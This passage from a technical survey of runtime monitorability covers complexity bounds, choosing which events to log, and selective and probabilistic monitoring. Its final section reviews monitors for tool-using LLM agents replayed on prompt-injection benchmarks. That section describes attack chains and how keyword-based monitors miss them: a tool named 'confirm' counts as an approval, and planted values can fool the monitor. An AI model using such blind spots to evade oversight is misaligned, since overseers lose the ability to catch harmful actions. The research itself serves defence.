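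Bauer (2010) had already claimed a PSPACE algorithm for LTL formulas in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*. Diekert and colleagues nevertheless call the exact complexity wide open, and Bollig still gives only their two bounds in 2026. Bauer also calls the related problem of deciding whether an LTL formula is a liveness property PSPACE-complete, whereas Diekert and colleagues call it EXPSPACE-complete. It is safer not to rely on Bauer's claimed PSPACE algorithm for LTL.

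Bollig states no complexity for partial logs, but an upper bound follows from the size of a belief set. The combined automaton has at most |Q|·2^O(|φ|) states, where |φ| is the length of the formula, and a belief set needs one bit per state. An algorithm can explore the belief sets one at a time without storing the whole graph, so the problem is in EXPSPACE. If the requirement is fixed, the number of bits is polynomial in the size of the model, so the problem is in PSPACE.

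It can't be much easier than that, even for the requirement "event s never occurs", as a variation on Bollig's proof for secrecy shows. Deciding whether a nondeterministic finite automaton N accepts every word is PSPACE-complete. For any such N, we can build a system that first chooses between s and p. After s, it produces arbitrary words, each followed by the marker #. After p, it does the same, but only with words that N accepts. The monitor sees every event except the first.

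If N accepts every word, the two branches produce the same logs and the monitor can never reach a verdict. If N rejects some word w, the system can always finish its current word after s and then produce w and #, which rules out p and proves the violation. So the requirement is monitorable exactly when N rejects some word.

| Requirement | Log | Model | Complexity of deciding monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|
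| Deterministic Büchi automaton | Complete | None | Polynomial time (Bauer) |
| Any Büchi automaton | Complete | None | PSPACE-complete (Diekert and colleagues) |
| LTL formula | Complete | None | PSPACE-hard, in EXPSPACE (Diekert and colleagues) |
| "s never occurs" | Partial | Finite automaton | PSPACE-complete |
| LTL formula | Partial | Finite automaton | PSPACE-hard, in EXPSPACE |

Unlike the test in the fourth row, the diagnosability test for the same requirement takes quadratic time, because it only looks for two conflicting runs. Showing that a requirement is not monitorable requires finding a log after which no verdict is possible, and a verdict depends on all the runs that fit the log.

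### Why a larger log can fail the test

The x and y example, like the hidden-fault example in the first section, shows that monitorability is not monotone, because observing more events can make a requirement unmonitorable. Here the monitor may log every event, but the set of all five events fails. A set passes exactly when it contains a or y and none of x, q and r, so only {a}, {y} and {a, y} pass out of 32 sets.

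As in the earlier example, expanding the log from {a} to {a, x} does not remove the verdict from any run. The monitor still reports "satisfied" in every run that begins with y and remains inconclusive in every run that begins with x.

Knowledge about the system can have a similar effect. Assumptions can make more requirements monitorable, and *Monitorability under assumptions* (Henzinger and Sarac, 2020) shows that they can also reduce the resources a monitor needs. But an assumption can also make a requirement non-monitorable. Diekert and colleagues point out that any requirement on traces of a and b becomes monitorable if one adds a third event c that no satisfying trace contains, because the monitor can wait for c, which would prove a violation. They compare this to checking a text file only for a particular unprintable character. If a model then shows that c cannot occur, the monitor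 can no longer reach that verdict, and the requirement may no longer be monitorable.

Cimatti and colleagues prove that, in real-time monitoring, the verdict is monotone in the observation and in the assumption, so more precise information can only refine the verdict.

### A target that deletion can use

The deletion procedure for diagnosability starts by testing the full set of events. It works only if the property being tested is monotone, meaning that a sufficient set stays sufficient when events are added. In the x and y example, the full set fails the monitorability test, so the procedure would stop and report that no set is sufficient, although three smaller sets are.

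One candidate is the weak standard from the first section, which requires a verdict on at least one run. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2025) calls it weak monitorability. Observing more events preserves it, because any run that led to a verdict still does. But it may be of little use. Grosen and colleagues give the example "if the run begins with a, then a occurs infinitely often". Any run that begins with another event satisfies this at once, but on a run that begins with a, the monitor never reaches a verdict.

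At the other extreme, one could demand a verdict in every run. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) studies this stronger guarantee for real-time requirements. The guarantee is also monotone, but no set of observed events can meet it in the x and y example.

A more practical target is to preserve every verdict that the full log would give, within a bounded number of steps. The full log contains every event that engineers can log. It always meets this target, and so does any set of events that contains a set that meets it.

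The paired-copy test needs only small changes. To check violations, the first copy carries a flag that changes when the monitor with the full log outputs "violated". The second copy is restricted to states with the prediction +. If both copies can produce the same log forever while the first keeps moving after its flag has changed, observing only the candidate set can miss a violation that the full log reveals. A second test swaps the roles to check "satisfied". The full-log monitor may be exponentially large, but it has to be built only once for all candidate sets.

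In the x and y example, 26 of the 32 sets now pass, and the irreducible ones are {a}, {y} and {x, q}. The set {x, q} passes because a q without an earlier x can only come from the y branch. The verdict comes at y with the full log, one step later with {a}, and two steps later with {x, q}. For the agent that deletes a file, the irreducible sets are {a, d} and {a, n}, as for diagnosability. The set {a}, which was monitorable but missed every unapproved deletion, no longer passes.

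This target is useful only to the extent that the full log yields verdicts. If it never yields one, even the empty set of events meets the target, so one should first check which runs get a verdict from the full log.

Choosing events separately for each clause of a long requirement is also risky. In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, a theory of finite traces with computer-checked proofs, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) explain that the verdict on a formula does not follow from the verdicts on its parts. For example, "a holds at some time or fails at some time" is true of every trace, so a monitor can judge it true before the first event, even though it cannot yet settle either half.

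For violations, consider these two clauses:

- The run begins with b, or q occurs infinitely often.
- The run begins with b, or q occurs only finitely often.

No finite log violates either clause alone, so observing no events preserves all violation verdicts for each clause. Together, however, the clauses require the run to begin with b. If it begins with another event, a complete log shows the violation at that event, but an empty log never shows it.

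### The minimum-set problem

The minimum-set problem is to decide whether observing at most k of the events that can be logged makes a requirement monitorable. An algorithm can guess such a set and test it in the same complexity class as the test alone, as in Cassez's argument for systems with clocks. The problem is therefore in EXPSPACE for LTL formulas, and in PSPACE when the requirement is fixed.

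The system built from the automaton N gives a matching lower bound for the fixed requirement "s never occurs". Let every event except s and p be loggable, and let k be large enough to allow logging all of them. If N accepts every word, neither the full log nor any smaller one ever gives a verdict. If N rejects some word, the full log is sufficient. Deciding whether a sufficient set exists is therefore PSPACE-hard, so the minimum-set problem for this requirement is PSPACE-complete, as is testing a single set.

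Preserving verdicts is easier in this respect. If the requirement is fixed and the full-log monitor is part of the input, the paired-copy test checks a candidate in polynomial time, so the minimum-set problem is in NP. The clique proof from the section on diagnosability also shows that the problem is NP-hard, if we add a silent loop at the start so that the system can avoid the fault forever. The search methods for diagnosability, including search by counterexample, then also apply.

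### Requirements with a "next step"

Deleting events from a trace moves the remaining ones closer together, which matters for the operator X ("next"). Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, simulate a rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste. One of their requirements is F(c ∧ X w), which means that at some point the rover finds a cut (c) and gives a warning (w) at the next step.

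Suppose each step is a single event and the rover moves (m) between finding the cut (c) and giving the warning (w). The run c m w does not meet the requirement so far. If m is not logged, the log is c w, and a program that evaluates the formula directly on it wrongly reports "satisfied". A monitor that tracks belief sets avoids this error by evaluating the formula on the runs that fit the log. Its verdict stays inconclusive because an unlogged event could have occurred between c and w.

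Without a model, this happens whenever the log omits even one event. A single X can therefore raise the minimum set from two events to all of Σ. There are several ways to avoid this:

- Log a tick at every step. The monitor then sees whether anything happened between c and w, and {c, w} is sufficient.
- Use a model that rules out other events between c and w.
- Change the requirement to F(c ∧ F w), a warning at some time after the cut. Logging c and w is again sufficient, and this may be what the engineer meant.

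Avoiding X does not always solve the problem. When each step is one event, a U b means that only a occurs before the first b. The run a m b violates this formula, but omitting m from the log leaves a b, which satisfies it. The agent's requirement ¬d U a does not have this problem, because an unlogged proposal or notice is neither a deletion nor an approval.

### "False" and "not seen"

Ferrando and Malvone also address a more basic mistake. Each step of their traces is a set of facts that hold at that moment, and a standard monitor treats any fact missing from a step as false. In one trace, the rover is at the first barrel, and at the next step it is at the second barrel and returning to base. Neither step includes a cut or gamma radiation. The standard monitor therefore reports that the rover correctly moved on from an undamaged barrel, and that it violated another requirement by abandoning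 its mission in the absence of gamma radiation. Both results may be wrong if the camera or the radiation sensor was not working.

To prevent this, Ferrando and Malvone replace each fact with two, one for "known to be true" and one for "known to be false". If neither is in the log, the monitor treats the fact as unknown. They rewrite the formula so that negation applies only to individual facts, then substitute the matching version for each. Facts that the monitor can't tell apart share one pair, and this grouping resembles a mask.

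A log can therefore need two kinds of record for the same fact. Positive reports of the cut and the warning are enough for the monitor to confirm that the rover warned about a cut. To confirm that the rover moved on from an undamaged barrel, the monitor needs a record that the camera inspected the barrel and detected no cut. A log that contains only detected cuts is sufficient for the first requirement but not for the second, unless the monitor can rely on the camera always working. Their "rational" monitor can also change what it observes during the run, like the dynamic observers of the previous section.

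### Clocks as evidence

With a clock, a monitor can sometimes reach a verdict when no event occurs. Grosen and colleagues give the example of a requirement that event *a* occurs within the first ten time units and event *b* does not occur within the first twenty. If *a* occurs at time 3 and event *c* at time 7, the verdict is still inconclusive. If nothing else happens, the verdict is "satisfied" at time 22. A monitor without a clock would need another event to establish that twenty units had passed.

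The example by Cimatti and colleagues in the first section has the same requirement, with a as the signal and b as the unobserved alarm. Their assumption allows a monitor to reach the verdict "satisfied" on some runs without observing b, but the monitor still needs b to report a violation. Suppose the only signal comes at time 0 and an alarm follows at time 15, which the assumption allows. A monitor that logs both events reports the violation at time 15. One that logs only the signal stays inconclusive forever, because the assumption can rule out an alarm but can't establish that one occurred.

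Their observations can also be less detailed than individual log entries, recording only that an event occurred exactly, at least or at most k times within an interval. For a requirement that limits how often something happens, a counter that the monitor reads periodically may therefore replace a record of each occurrence.

Real time makes it harder to test a set of observed events automatically. Grosen and colleagues prove that, with a complete log, monitorability is decidable for requirements given as deterministic timed automata and undecidable for nondeterministic ones. Bollig notes that combining clocks with reasoning about what an observer knows quickly leads to undecidable problems. So the belief-set procedure has no general counterpart for timed systems, although the test for diagnosability does.

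### Logs with missing or reordered entries

A faulty channel may delete any entry from a log, whereas an observation set always deletes the same, known kinds of events. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) mentions messages from the Mars Science Laboratory that arrive out of order and lost telemetry that causes spurious readings in drones. Its logic, EDMon, has operators for four kinds of noise: lost entries, repeated entries, swapped neighbouring entries, and wrong entries in place of the right ones. These operators can be combined and repeated. Formulas can then express whether a log still determines the truth of a requirement after a given kind of noise.

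Every event in an irreducible set is needed, so the set may no longer be enough if the channel loses entries. Suppose the channel to the agent's monitor can lose one entry. If it loses the approval, a, from the run p a d n, the log matches that of the unapproved run p d n, even if the monitor logs all four events. Choosing different events to observe can't help, because the runs differ only in the approval.

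The system could add a second record of approval, say an event g that the approval service produces right after a. With a reliable channel, observing either a or g and either d or n is still enough. If one entry may be lost, the monitor needs all four events, which doubles the size of the minimum set. At least one sign of approval then always arrives before any sign of deletion in an approved run, and at least one sign of deletion arrives in an unapproved run.

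If no entry disappears but two neighbouring entries may be swapped, monitoring the original agent requires observing three events. With {a, d}, an unapproved run produces the log d, which could also be the start of an approved run whose entries arrive as d a. With {a, d, n}, an unapproved run produces d n or n d. With only one swap, no approved run can produce a log that starts with either pair, so the monitor can report the violation at the second entry.

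## Skipping events in probabilistic systems and measured savings (2018–2025)

The dynamic observers described earlier limit how much they observe in the worst run. If some runs are much more common than others, a monitor can instead aim to observe little on average. *Selective Monitoring* (Grigore and Kiefer, 2018) looks for the lowest average number of observations a monitor can make without losing any verdicts. The work is motivated by software in production, where developers usually turn runtime verification off because of its overhead.

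### Policies that may skip events

The system is a Markov chain, a finite automaton with a probability on each transition, and it emits one event at each step. The monitor either observes the event or skips it, and counts the steps it skips. An observation policy decides whether to observe the next event, based on the record of observed events and skipped steps so far. The game-based dynamic observers instead choose which events to watch for.

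The requirement is a deterministic automaton that enters a permanent final state when, for example, a violation occurs. The monitor can give a verdict when the probability of ever reaching that state, given the record, is 0 or 1. These verdicts differ slightly from the conclusive verdicts in earlier sections because they ignore runs with probability zero. Suppose an agent never stops deleting files and has a 1% chance of skipping approval each time. It will eventually violate the requirement with probability 1, so the monitor can give the verdict "violated" before the first event.

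A policy is *feasible* if it reaches a verdict with the same probability as a monitor that observes everything. No policy can reach one with higher probability, because observing a skipped event can only rule out possible runs. The *cost* of a run is the number of observations the monitor makes before the verdict, and the *expected cost* is the average over all runs, weighted by probability.

A feasible policy may not reach a verdict in every run. In one example, a system emits a forever with probability ½ and otherwise emits b at some point, and the monitor has to determine whether b occurs. A monitor that observes every event reaches a verdict only in the runs with a b. A feasible policy must also reach a verdict in those runs, so it can never stop observing in the others, and its expected cost is infinite. Grigore and Kiefer prove that deciding whether a finite expected cost is possible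 is PSPACE-complete. A finite expected cost is always possible if a monitor that observes every event reaches a verdict with probability 1.

### Why no algorithm finds the lowest cost in general

Even when a feasible policy can keep the expected number of observations finite, no algorithm can decide for every system whether some feasible policy keeps it below 3. Grigore and Kiefer prove this by reduction from the known undecidable problem of whether a probabilistic automaton, which moves at random as it reads a word, accepts some word with probability above ½.

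They build a Markov chain that secretly enters one of two copies of itself at the start, and the monitor must find out which. The chain then repeatedly emits a block of four bits and a single letter:

- The letter reveals the copy with probability ⅓. Otherwise, it is an input for the probabilistic automaton, which the chain simulates. A monitor that looks only at these letters needs three observations on average.
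- The four bits always reveal the copy. If the first two bits agree, they are enough, and otherwise the monitor needs all four. They agree with the probability p that the automaton accepts the word it has read so far.

Reading a block therefore takes 2p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 2p observations on average, which is below 3 exactly when p is above ½. A policy can get below 3 only by waiting for a word with p above ½ and then reading the next block, so an algorithm that could decide whether this is possible would solve the undecidable problem.

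The best choice depends on how likely each hidden state is, given the record. A finite system has finitely many belief sets, but the probabilities within them can take infinitely many values.

### Skipping until the last safe moment

The problem becomes much easier if each event reveals the state of the Markov chain, meaning that a given event always leads to the same state. The monitor may still lack information that matters for the requirement. For example, a notice may reveal what the agent can do next but not whether an approval came earlier. Grigore and Kiefer prove that for such chains a verdict comes with probability 1 and the lowest expected number of observations can be computed in polynomial time.

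The policy is to skip events until skipping one more could lose a verdict, then observe the next event and repeat. In the example of the agent that deletes files one after another, an approved round is again a proposal (p), approval (a), deletion (d) and notice (n). Suppose the agent gets approval with probability 0.9 and otherwise deletes the file without it. After each notice, it is equally likely to propose another file or to stop. The requirement is that each deletion has its own approval.

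| Events skipped at the start | What may have happened | What the next event would show | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | a if approved, d if not | Yes |
| 2 | p a, or p d | d if approved, n if not | Yes |
| 3 | p a d, or p d n | n if approved, p or silence if not | Yes |
| 4 | p a d n, or p d n and one more step | Silence is possible either way | No |

The monitor skips three events and observes the fourth. If it skipped four, the agent might already have stopped, and the monitor would see no more events whether or not the deletion had approval. If the fourth event is not a notice, the agent has violated the requirement.

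If the observed event is a notice, the monitor can skip two more events and observe the third. A deletion there means the agent got approval for the second file, a notice means it did not, and no event means the agent has stopped. After a deletion, the monitor can skip three events and observe the fourth, and the same three outcomes have the same meanings.

This policy makes about 2.6 observations on average, while a monitor that observes every event until the verdict makes about 7.7. If the probability of approval were 0.6 instead of 0.9, the averages would be about 1.9 and 5. The policy would still skip the same events, because the table depends only on which events are possible.

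The policy is optimal whatever the probabilities are. Under any feasible policy, the monitor must observe no later than the last safe moment, or it would lose the verdict in some runs. Observing earlier gives no lasting advantage, because an observation at the last safe moment still reveals everything about the past that could affect the verdict.

Grigore and Kiefer's algorithm finds the last safe moment by following two possible runs side by side, much like the paired-copy test. It searches for the shortest path to a point where both runs could produce the same next event but need different verdicts. If such a point exists, the number of safe skips is less than |S|²·|Q|², where |S| and |Q| are the numbers of states of the system and the requirement.

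Sometimes any number of skips is safe. In another example, the system remains undecided with probability ⅓ at each step, and once it is decided, every later event reveals the verdict. The expected number of observations is 1.5 if the monitor looks at every event, 1.125 if it skips one event before each look, and about 1.04 if it skips two. Skipping more events brings this number closer to 1, but it never reaches 1.

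The cost does not include delay. The monitor in the agent example reports an unapproved deletion one or two steps after it happens, so it can't block the deletion. The monitor also has the overhead of counting steps.

### Eleven Java projects

To estimate the savings for real software, Grigore and Kiefer added their algorithms to Facebook's Infer, a program that analyses code without running it. They applied it to 11 of the most forked Java projects on GitHub, which have about 107,000 methods according to their table. Java programs use objects called iterators to go through a collection. The requirement was that a program must not call an iterator's "next" twice without calling "hasNext" in between.

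Infer produced a graph of the possible paths through each method and the methods it calls. Grigore and Kiefer turned these graphs into Markov chains by drawing the transition probabilities at random several times. They computed the lowest expected number of observations and divided it by the expected number for a monitor that observes everything until it reaches a verdict.

In more than 90% of cases, Infer could settle the question without any observations. The savings in the table are for the remaining 2,693 monitors:

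| Project | Monitors | Median share of observations still needed | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| guava | 1,126 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| clojure | 219 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| okhttp | 110 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| RxJava | 83 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| tomcat | 343 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| dubbo | 91 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| jadx | 204 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| deeplearning4j | 262 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| fastjson | 204 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| AndroidUtilCode | 39 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
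| leakcanary | 12 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

On average, the monitors needed about half the observations. Individual monitors varied much more than the project medians. One project, guava, accounts for 42% of the monitors.

These figures come from models, and Grigore and Kiefer did not measure how much faster a program would run. Halving the observations may save less than half the overhead if counting skipped events itself adds much overhead. The experiment also covers only one simple requirement, and its method needs events that reveal the program's state. It therefore gives little indication of the savings for other requirements, or for systems whose next step depends on data that the events don't show. For comparison, *An In-depth Study of Runtime Verification Overheads during Software Testing* (2024) examined the overhead of monitoring unit tests in 1,571 open-source projects against 160 specifications.

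### Ignoring events that cannot change the verdict

Ferrando and Cardoso (2025), in *Towards partial monitoring*, reduce the number of events a monitor must observe without using a model of the system. They extend the standard monitor of Bauer and colleagues so that it reports, at each state, which events it still needs. Until its state changes, the monitor can ignore any event that would leave it in the same state. It also has a fourth output, "give up", for states from which it can't reach a verdict.

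Their case study is a simulated rover that inspects tanks in a nuclear facility. One requirement is that radiation readings stay low until one of two things happens:

- The rover gets a high reading and later moves to decontamination.
- The rover gets a medium reading and then inspects tanks infinitely often.

At first, the monitor can ignore low readings, because they don't change its state. After a high reading, it needs to observe only the move to decontamination, which gives the verdict "satisfied". After a medium reading, no finite number of inspections can show whether the requirement holds, so the monitor stops observing without reaching a verdict. For another requirement, the monitor can ignore the radiation sensor once the camera has detected a cut in a tank and the next reading no longer matters.

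Unlike Grigore and Kiefer's policy, this method gives every verdict at the same moment as a monitor that observes every event. It cannot skip an event that might change the monitor's state, even if one could tell from a model that a later event reveals the same information.

The paper's algorithm is safer to implement than its formal definition of a needed event. The definition keeps an event only if removing it from the log and from the set of possible events would change the monitor's current output. In the rover example, the output at the start is "inconclusive" with or without high readings, so the definition would drop them. If the rover then got a high reading and moved to decontamination, the monitor would receive only the move and wrongly report a violation. The algorithm avoids this by keeping every event that leads to a different state.

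Ferrando and Cardoso tested their tool on more than 10,000 random LTL formulas. Building a partial monitor took about as long as building a standard one, and the monitor for the rover requirement took less than 0.05 seconds. On random traces, the partial monitors made it possible to drop more than half the data. The savings were slightly larger for safety requirements than for requirements that a finite trace can satisfy.

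Part of this saving may come from early verdicts, after which a partial monitor needs no more events. Random traces probably violate many random safety requirements early, whereas a working system should rarely violate its requirements. The monitor that Grigore and Kiefer use for comparison also stops at the verdict, which excludes this effect, so the two results of "about half" measure different things.

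Users who only want alarms can turn the monitor off even earlier. Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022) show in *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* that every LTL requirement has a closest safety requirement that it implies, and that both have exactly the same "violated" verdicts. Once the log satisfies the safety requirement, the monitor can no longer detect a violation. After a high radiation reading, for example, the rover's monitor can still confirm that the run is good but can never report a violation, because the rover may always move to decontamination later.

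### Fixed overhead budgets

Some systems don't have the resources to make all the observations that a lossless policy needs. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (2013) describes software monitoring with controllable overhead, which turns monitoring on and off so that the overhead never exceeds a set limit. The log then has gaps in which any number of events may have occurred, so the monitor may miss a verdict that it would reach with a complete log.

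*Adaptive runtime verification* (Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues, 2013) uses a probabilistic model to predict how likely each monitored part of the system is to violate its requirement soon, and gives more of the monitoring budget to the parts with the highest risk. If ten agents were deleting files and the budget allowed monitoring only three at a time, the monitor would prioritize agents that had just made a proposal, because their next step could be an unapproved deletion.

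*Adaptive Runtime Verification* handles the gaps by estimating the probability that the run satisfies the requirement. This estimate depends on the model's probabilities, unlike the choice of which events to skip in selective monitoring. Suppose the monitor observes the agent's proposal and its later deletion, with a gap in between, and the model gives approval a probability of 0.9. The monitor can then report only a 90% chance that the agent had approval, and it will still report 90% if the agent has recently begun to skip approval half the time.

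*Runtime Verification with Particle Filtering* (Kalajdzic, Bartocci and colleagues) presents a method that lets the user trade overhead against uncertainty. The method represents the program's possible states by a sample of guesses, called particles. Longer or more frequent gaps in observation reduce overhead, and using fewer particles reduces computation, but both make the estimate less accurate.

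A fixed budget suits systems in which a slowdown would itself cause a failure, such as software with strict deadlines. It is less suitable when every violation of a rule must be caught, because a violation may occur while events are being skipped.

### A confidence score instead of certainty

Even a complete log isn't enough to decide requirements such as "the tool sends notices infinitely often". A partial monitor stops checking this requirement at once. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) instead presents a monitor that gives a provisional verdict of "true" or "false" with a confidence score. The system must be a finite Markov chain, but its size and transitions can be unknown. The monitor must observe every state the system visits and requires a lower bound p_min on the probability of any possible transition.

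The monitor builds the Markov chain that best fits the run so far, using only the states and transitions observed. In this chain, the run will keep returning to the same group of states forever, so it satisfies the requirement with probability either 0 or 1, which determines the verdict. If the system has just entered a state for the first time, the monitor reports "inconclusive" unless the standard monitor already has a verdict.

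The verdict could be wrong if the system can still leave the group through a transition that the monitor hasn't seen. The score is therefore

(1 / (1 − p_min))^m,

where m is the number of times the run has left the least-visited state in the group. A score of 100 means that the observed run is at least 100 times as likely under the best-fitting chain as under any chain where the verdict might be wrong. It does not mean that the verdict is 99% certain. With p_min = 0.05, a score of 100 requires leaving every state in the group at least 90 times. With p_min = 0.01, it requires 459 times.

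Fischer proves that, with probability 1, the verdict eventually becomes correct and the score then grows without limit. Unlike a conclusive verdict, this verdict may change before then.

The score can be misleading if the user sets the bound p_min too high. Suppose the tool has a 0.1% chance of failing permanently each time it sends a notice, but the user has set p_min to 0.01. The tool will eventually stop sending notices, so the requirement is false. But it has a 63% chance of surviving its first 459 notices, and the monitor could then report "true" with a score of 100.

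In a small experiment, Fischer estimated how often a system satisfies its requirement, using the score to decide when to stop observing each test run. The true probability was about 0.58. The estimate approached this value faster than it did when every run had the same number of steps, provided the group of recurring states was small. The method was less efficient with a large group because the monitor needed many steps to visit every state often enough.

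## What logs of tool-using AI agents can decide (2025–2026)

Unlike the agent in the running example, real agents rarely come with a model that lists their possible runs. A language model chooses each step after reading instructions, emails and web pages, and nobody can write down a finite automaton for everything it might do. A monitor for such an agent therefore has to rely almost entirely on the log.

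### What an agent's log holds

A typical log contains the user's messages, the agent's messages, the agent's tool calls with their arguments, and the results that the tools return. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill, the log may show the request, a call that opens the bill, the text of the bill, and a call to a payment tool with an account number and an amount. (Some logs also include the model's written reasoning, which the next section covers.)

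An event is a record with several fields, and leaving out a field works like a mask. If a log keeps tool names but drops their arguments, a payment to the landlord looks the same as a payment to a thief.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft open standard, defines an entry for each tool call with fields for the tool's name, its type and an identifier for the call. Fields for the call's arguments and result are optional. OpenTelemetry advises developers not to record messages by default, because they are often large and sensitive. The entry has no field for approval. With the default fields, a monitor can see that the agent called a payment tool, but not whom it paid or whether anyone had approved the payment.

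### Five requirements on recorded runs

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested what existing logs can support. They ran no agents themselves and instead replayed runs that three benchmarks already provide:

- AgentDojo tests prompt injection, an attack in which text planted in an email or web page tries to make an agent act against its user. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built it with 97 user tasks in four settings: banking, Slack, travel and office work.
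- STAC contains 483 attacks, each a chain of tool calls that look harmless one by one and end in a harmful step.
- *R-Judge* (2024) contains agent records with labels for safe and unsafe behaviour.

The monitor was MonPoly, an existing program that checks requirements written in metric first-order temporal logic. This logic extends the temporal logic of the earlier sections with time limits and variables for data, so a requirement can refer to the same file or payee in two places. For example, G(delete(x) → P approved(x)) means that every deletion of a file x comes after an approval for x. P again stands for "at some point up to now".

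Kekatos and colleagues wrote five requirements of this form. Each demands an earlier approval for one type of action:

1. Destroying something, for example by deleting or cancelling it.
2. Removing a protection, for example by disabling or unlocking it.
3. Committing money.
4. Sending or sharing data.
5. Operating a device or changing a configuration.

A program used keywords in the tools' names to sort the tool calls into these types and to recognise approvals. But a tool name that contains "confirm" doesn't show that a person agreed to anything. Every chain in STAC is an attack, and one contains the calls search_db, read, confirm_for_deletion and delete. The program ignores the first two and treats the third as an approval and the fourth as a destructive action, so the monitor reports no violation.

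The keywords caused another error. The first list contained "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also occurs in "slack". Whenever an agent added someone to a Slack workspace or removed someone from one, the monitor counted this as an approval and raised no alarms for the rest of the run. After Kekatos and colleagues corrected this, the share of successful attacks flagged in the Slack setting rose from 40.3% to 63.9%.

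The final rates were:

| Recorded runs | Number of runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 483 | 71.8% |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,931 | 70.1% |
| Benign AgentDojo runs | 123 | 29.3% |
| Unsafe R-Judge records | 301 | 23.6% |
| Safe R-Judge records | 270 | 16.3% |

A monitor that flags almost three in ten harmless runs can help people choose which runs to review, but blocking every action it flags would interrupt too much ordinary work. R-Judge has the lowest detection rate because the harm in most of its unsafe records comes from what the agent writes, such as bad advice or a leaked secret, and the five requirements don't cover the content of text.

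The AgentDojo figures come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Across the 22 models with recorded runs and no added defence, the monitor flagged 48.4% to 91.7% of successful attacks and 16.7% to 34.8% of benign runs. The replay doesn't cover the newer runs from *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), which evaluated 13 models from six providers on the same four settings.

There are also only 123 benign runs, so the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is 22% to 38%. The way the program sorts tools matters about as much. Under three other ways of sorting them, the monitor flagged 69.0% to 79.9% of the attacks and 26.0% to 43.9% of the benign runs.

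In the replay, the first alarm came before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful attacks, usually by only one or two calls. In another 17.7%, it came at that call, which is still early enough to block it if the monitor checks each call before the tool runs it. Because the replay is offline, it can't show what an agent would do after a monitor blocked one of its actions, or how many harmless tasks would fail.

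### How "approved before deletion" becomes "a deletion happened"

The monitor for "approved before deletion" raises an alarm when delete(x) is true and P approved(x) is false. The AgentDojo runs contain no approvals, so P approved(x) is false at every step and the monitor raises an alarm at every deletion.

The other four requirements reduce in the same way, so the monitor only flags risky actions. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a set of keyword rules would reach the same verdicts. The monitor raises false alarms because users often ask the agent to send an email or pay a bill. In the banking setting, the five requirements together flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of benign runs. In the travel setting, where agents seldom pay or send anything, they flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of benign runs.

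The monitor in the replay reports "violated" after each deletion because it treats unobserved events as false, like the standard monitor on Ferrando and Malvone's rover. A monitor that accounted for approvals being unobservable would report "inconclusive" instead.

In AgentDojo, though, the monitor's verdict happens to be correct. The agent receives one instruction and then works alone, so nobody approves its individual actions. Every run with a deletion therefore violates the requirement, including the harmless ones. A more careful monitor or a more detailed log would not change that. The requirement can't distinguish attacks from ordinary work when neither involves an approval.

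### Adding one field at a time

To find out what each field contributes, Kekatos and colleagues took GPT-4o's banking runs and gave the monitor more information in steps. They used only the requirement about payments and refined it whenever a new field allowed this:

| What the monitor can use | What it flags | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | Any payment | 79.2% | 44.0% |
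| Also the recipient | A payment to a payee not seen earlier in account data | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Also where the recipient came from | A payment to a payee that no lookup by the agent returned | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Also approvals | A payment without an approval for it | Cannot be evaluated | Cannot be evaluated |
| Also times and states | A payment whose approval is too old | Cannot be evaluated | Cannot be evaluated |

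(The 79.2% here and the 79.2% of benign runs in the previous subsection are the same by coincidence.)

Logging the recipient helps distinguish runs that contain the same actions. Kekatos and colleagues describe two runs in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the inbox holds a supplier's invoice, and the supplier's account number also appears among the past transactions. In the attack, the account number appears only in the text of an email. If the log records only actions, it is the same for both runs, so no monitor can tell them apart. If it also includes the recipient and the results of the lookup, the logs differ. OpenTelemetry makes recording these arguments and results optional.

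Observing the recipient as well as the actions improves the monitor modestly. It reduces the number of benign runs flagged from 11 to 6 of 25 (a 45% reduction), but also reduces the number of successful banking attacks flagged from 456 to 403 of 576 (a 12% loss). If 10 of every 1,000 runs were successful attacks and the rest were benign, a monitor that observes only actions would raise about 8 correct alarms and 436 false ones. Adding the recipient would change this to about 7 correct alarms and 238 false ones, so most alarms would still be false.

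A difference of five benign runs is also too small to measure the effect precisely. Kekatos and colleagues therefore combined 700 benign banking runs from many models, and checking the recipient removed 75 false alarms. It couldn't have added any, because the refined requirement flags only payments that the original also flags. The better evidence is that it removed a much larger share of the false alarms than of the correct ones. In the office setting, a similar rule flagged emails to people who weren't in the user's contacts or calendar. It had a smaller effect, lowering detection from 42.5% to 39.2% and false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9%.

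A new payee can be legitimate, as when a user pays a company for the first time. To check whether the user agreed to that payment, the monitor needs a record of the user's approval, and the 1,545 banking runs contain no approvals. They also contain no timestamps, so the monitor couldn't check how old an approval was even if it had one.

Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to show that MonPoly can handle time limits. One requirement allowed the agent to export data only with a consent less than 24 hours old. MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after the consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours. Because the logs were written for this test, they don't measure how often agents break such rules in practice.

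### Values that outsiders can write

In the table, recording where a recipient came from changes neither rate. It helps only when someone tries to deceive the monitor. An agent's log contains text from emails and web pages, so an outsider may be able to insert a value that the monitor mistakes for account data.

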